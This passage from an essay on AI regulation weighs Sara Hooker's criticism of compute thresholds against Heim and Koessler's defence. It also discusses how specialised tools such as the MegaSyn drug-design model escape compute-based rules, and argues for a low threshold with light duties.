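The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari quotes her, fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. One of her reasons is that the thresholds leave out compute used for inference. She also argues that legislators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

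Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. Unpredictable abilities are a problem for a rule that treats compute as a measure of danger, but they are a good reason to use compute as a filter, which only requires that large models be tested. Regulators can update the threshold as technology changes. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

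Events have supported Hooker's view of the pace of change. Within about two years of that exchange, developers were relying heavily on inference, and Anthropic was releasing frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations. A filter remains useful through such changes only if somebody adjusts it quickly, and in the American states only legislators can. The defence is stronger on what the thresholds are for. The current laws mostly require reports, tests and plans, and Hooker's objections would be far more damaging to a law that banned every model above a certain size or certified every model below it as safe.

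Specialised models are harder to cover with compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Such tools need very little compute compared with a large language model. President Biden's executive order tried to cover some of them with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But outsiders would struggle to check what data a developer had used, and some dangerous tools may need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

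A low threshold with light duties is better than a high one with heavy duties, because later tests cannot catch a dangerous model that the threshold misses. The first stage would then have to be simple enough for a start-up to complete in a few days and for an office of 36 people to review.
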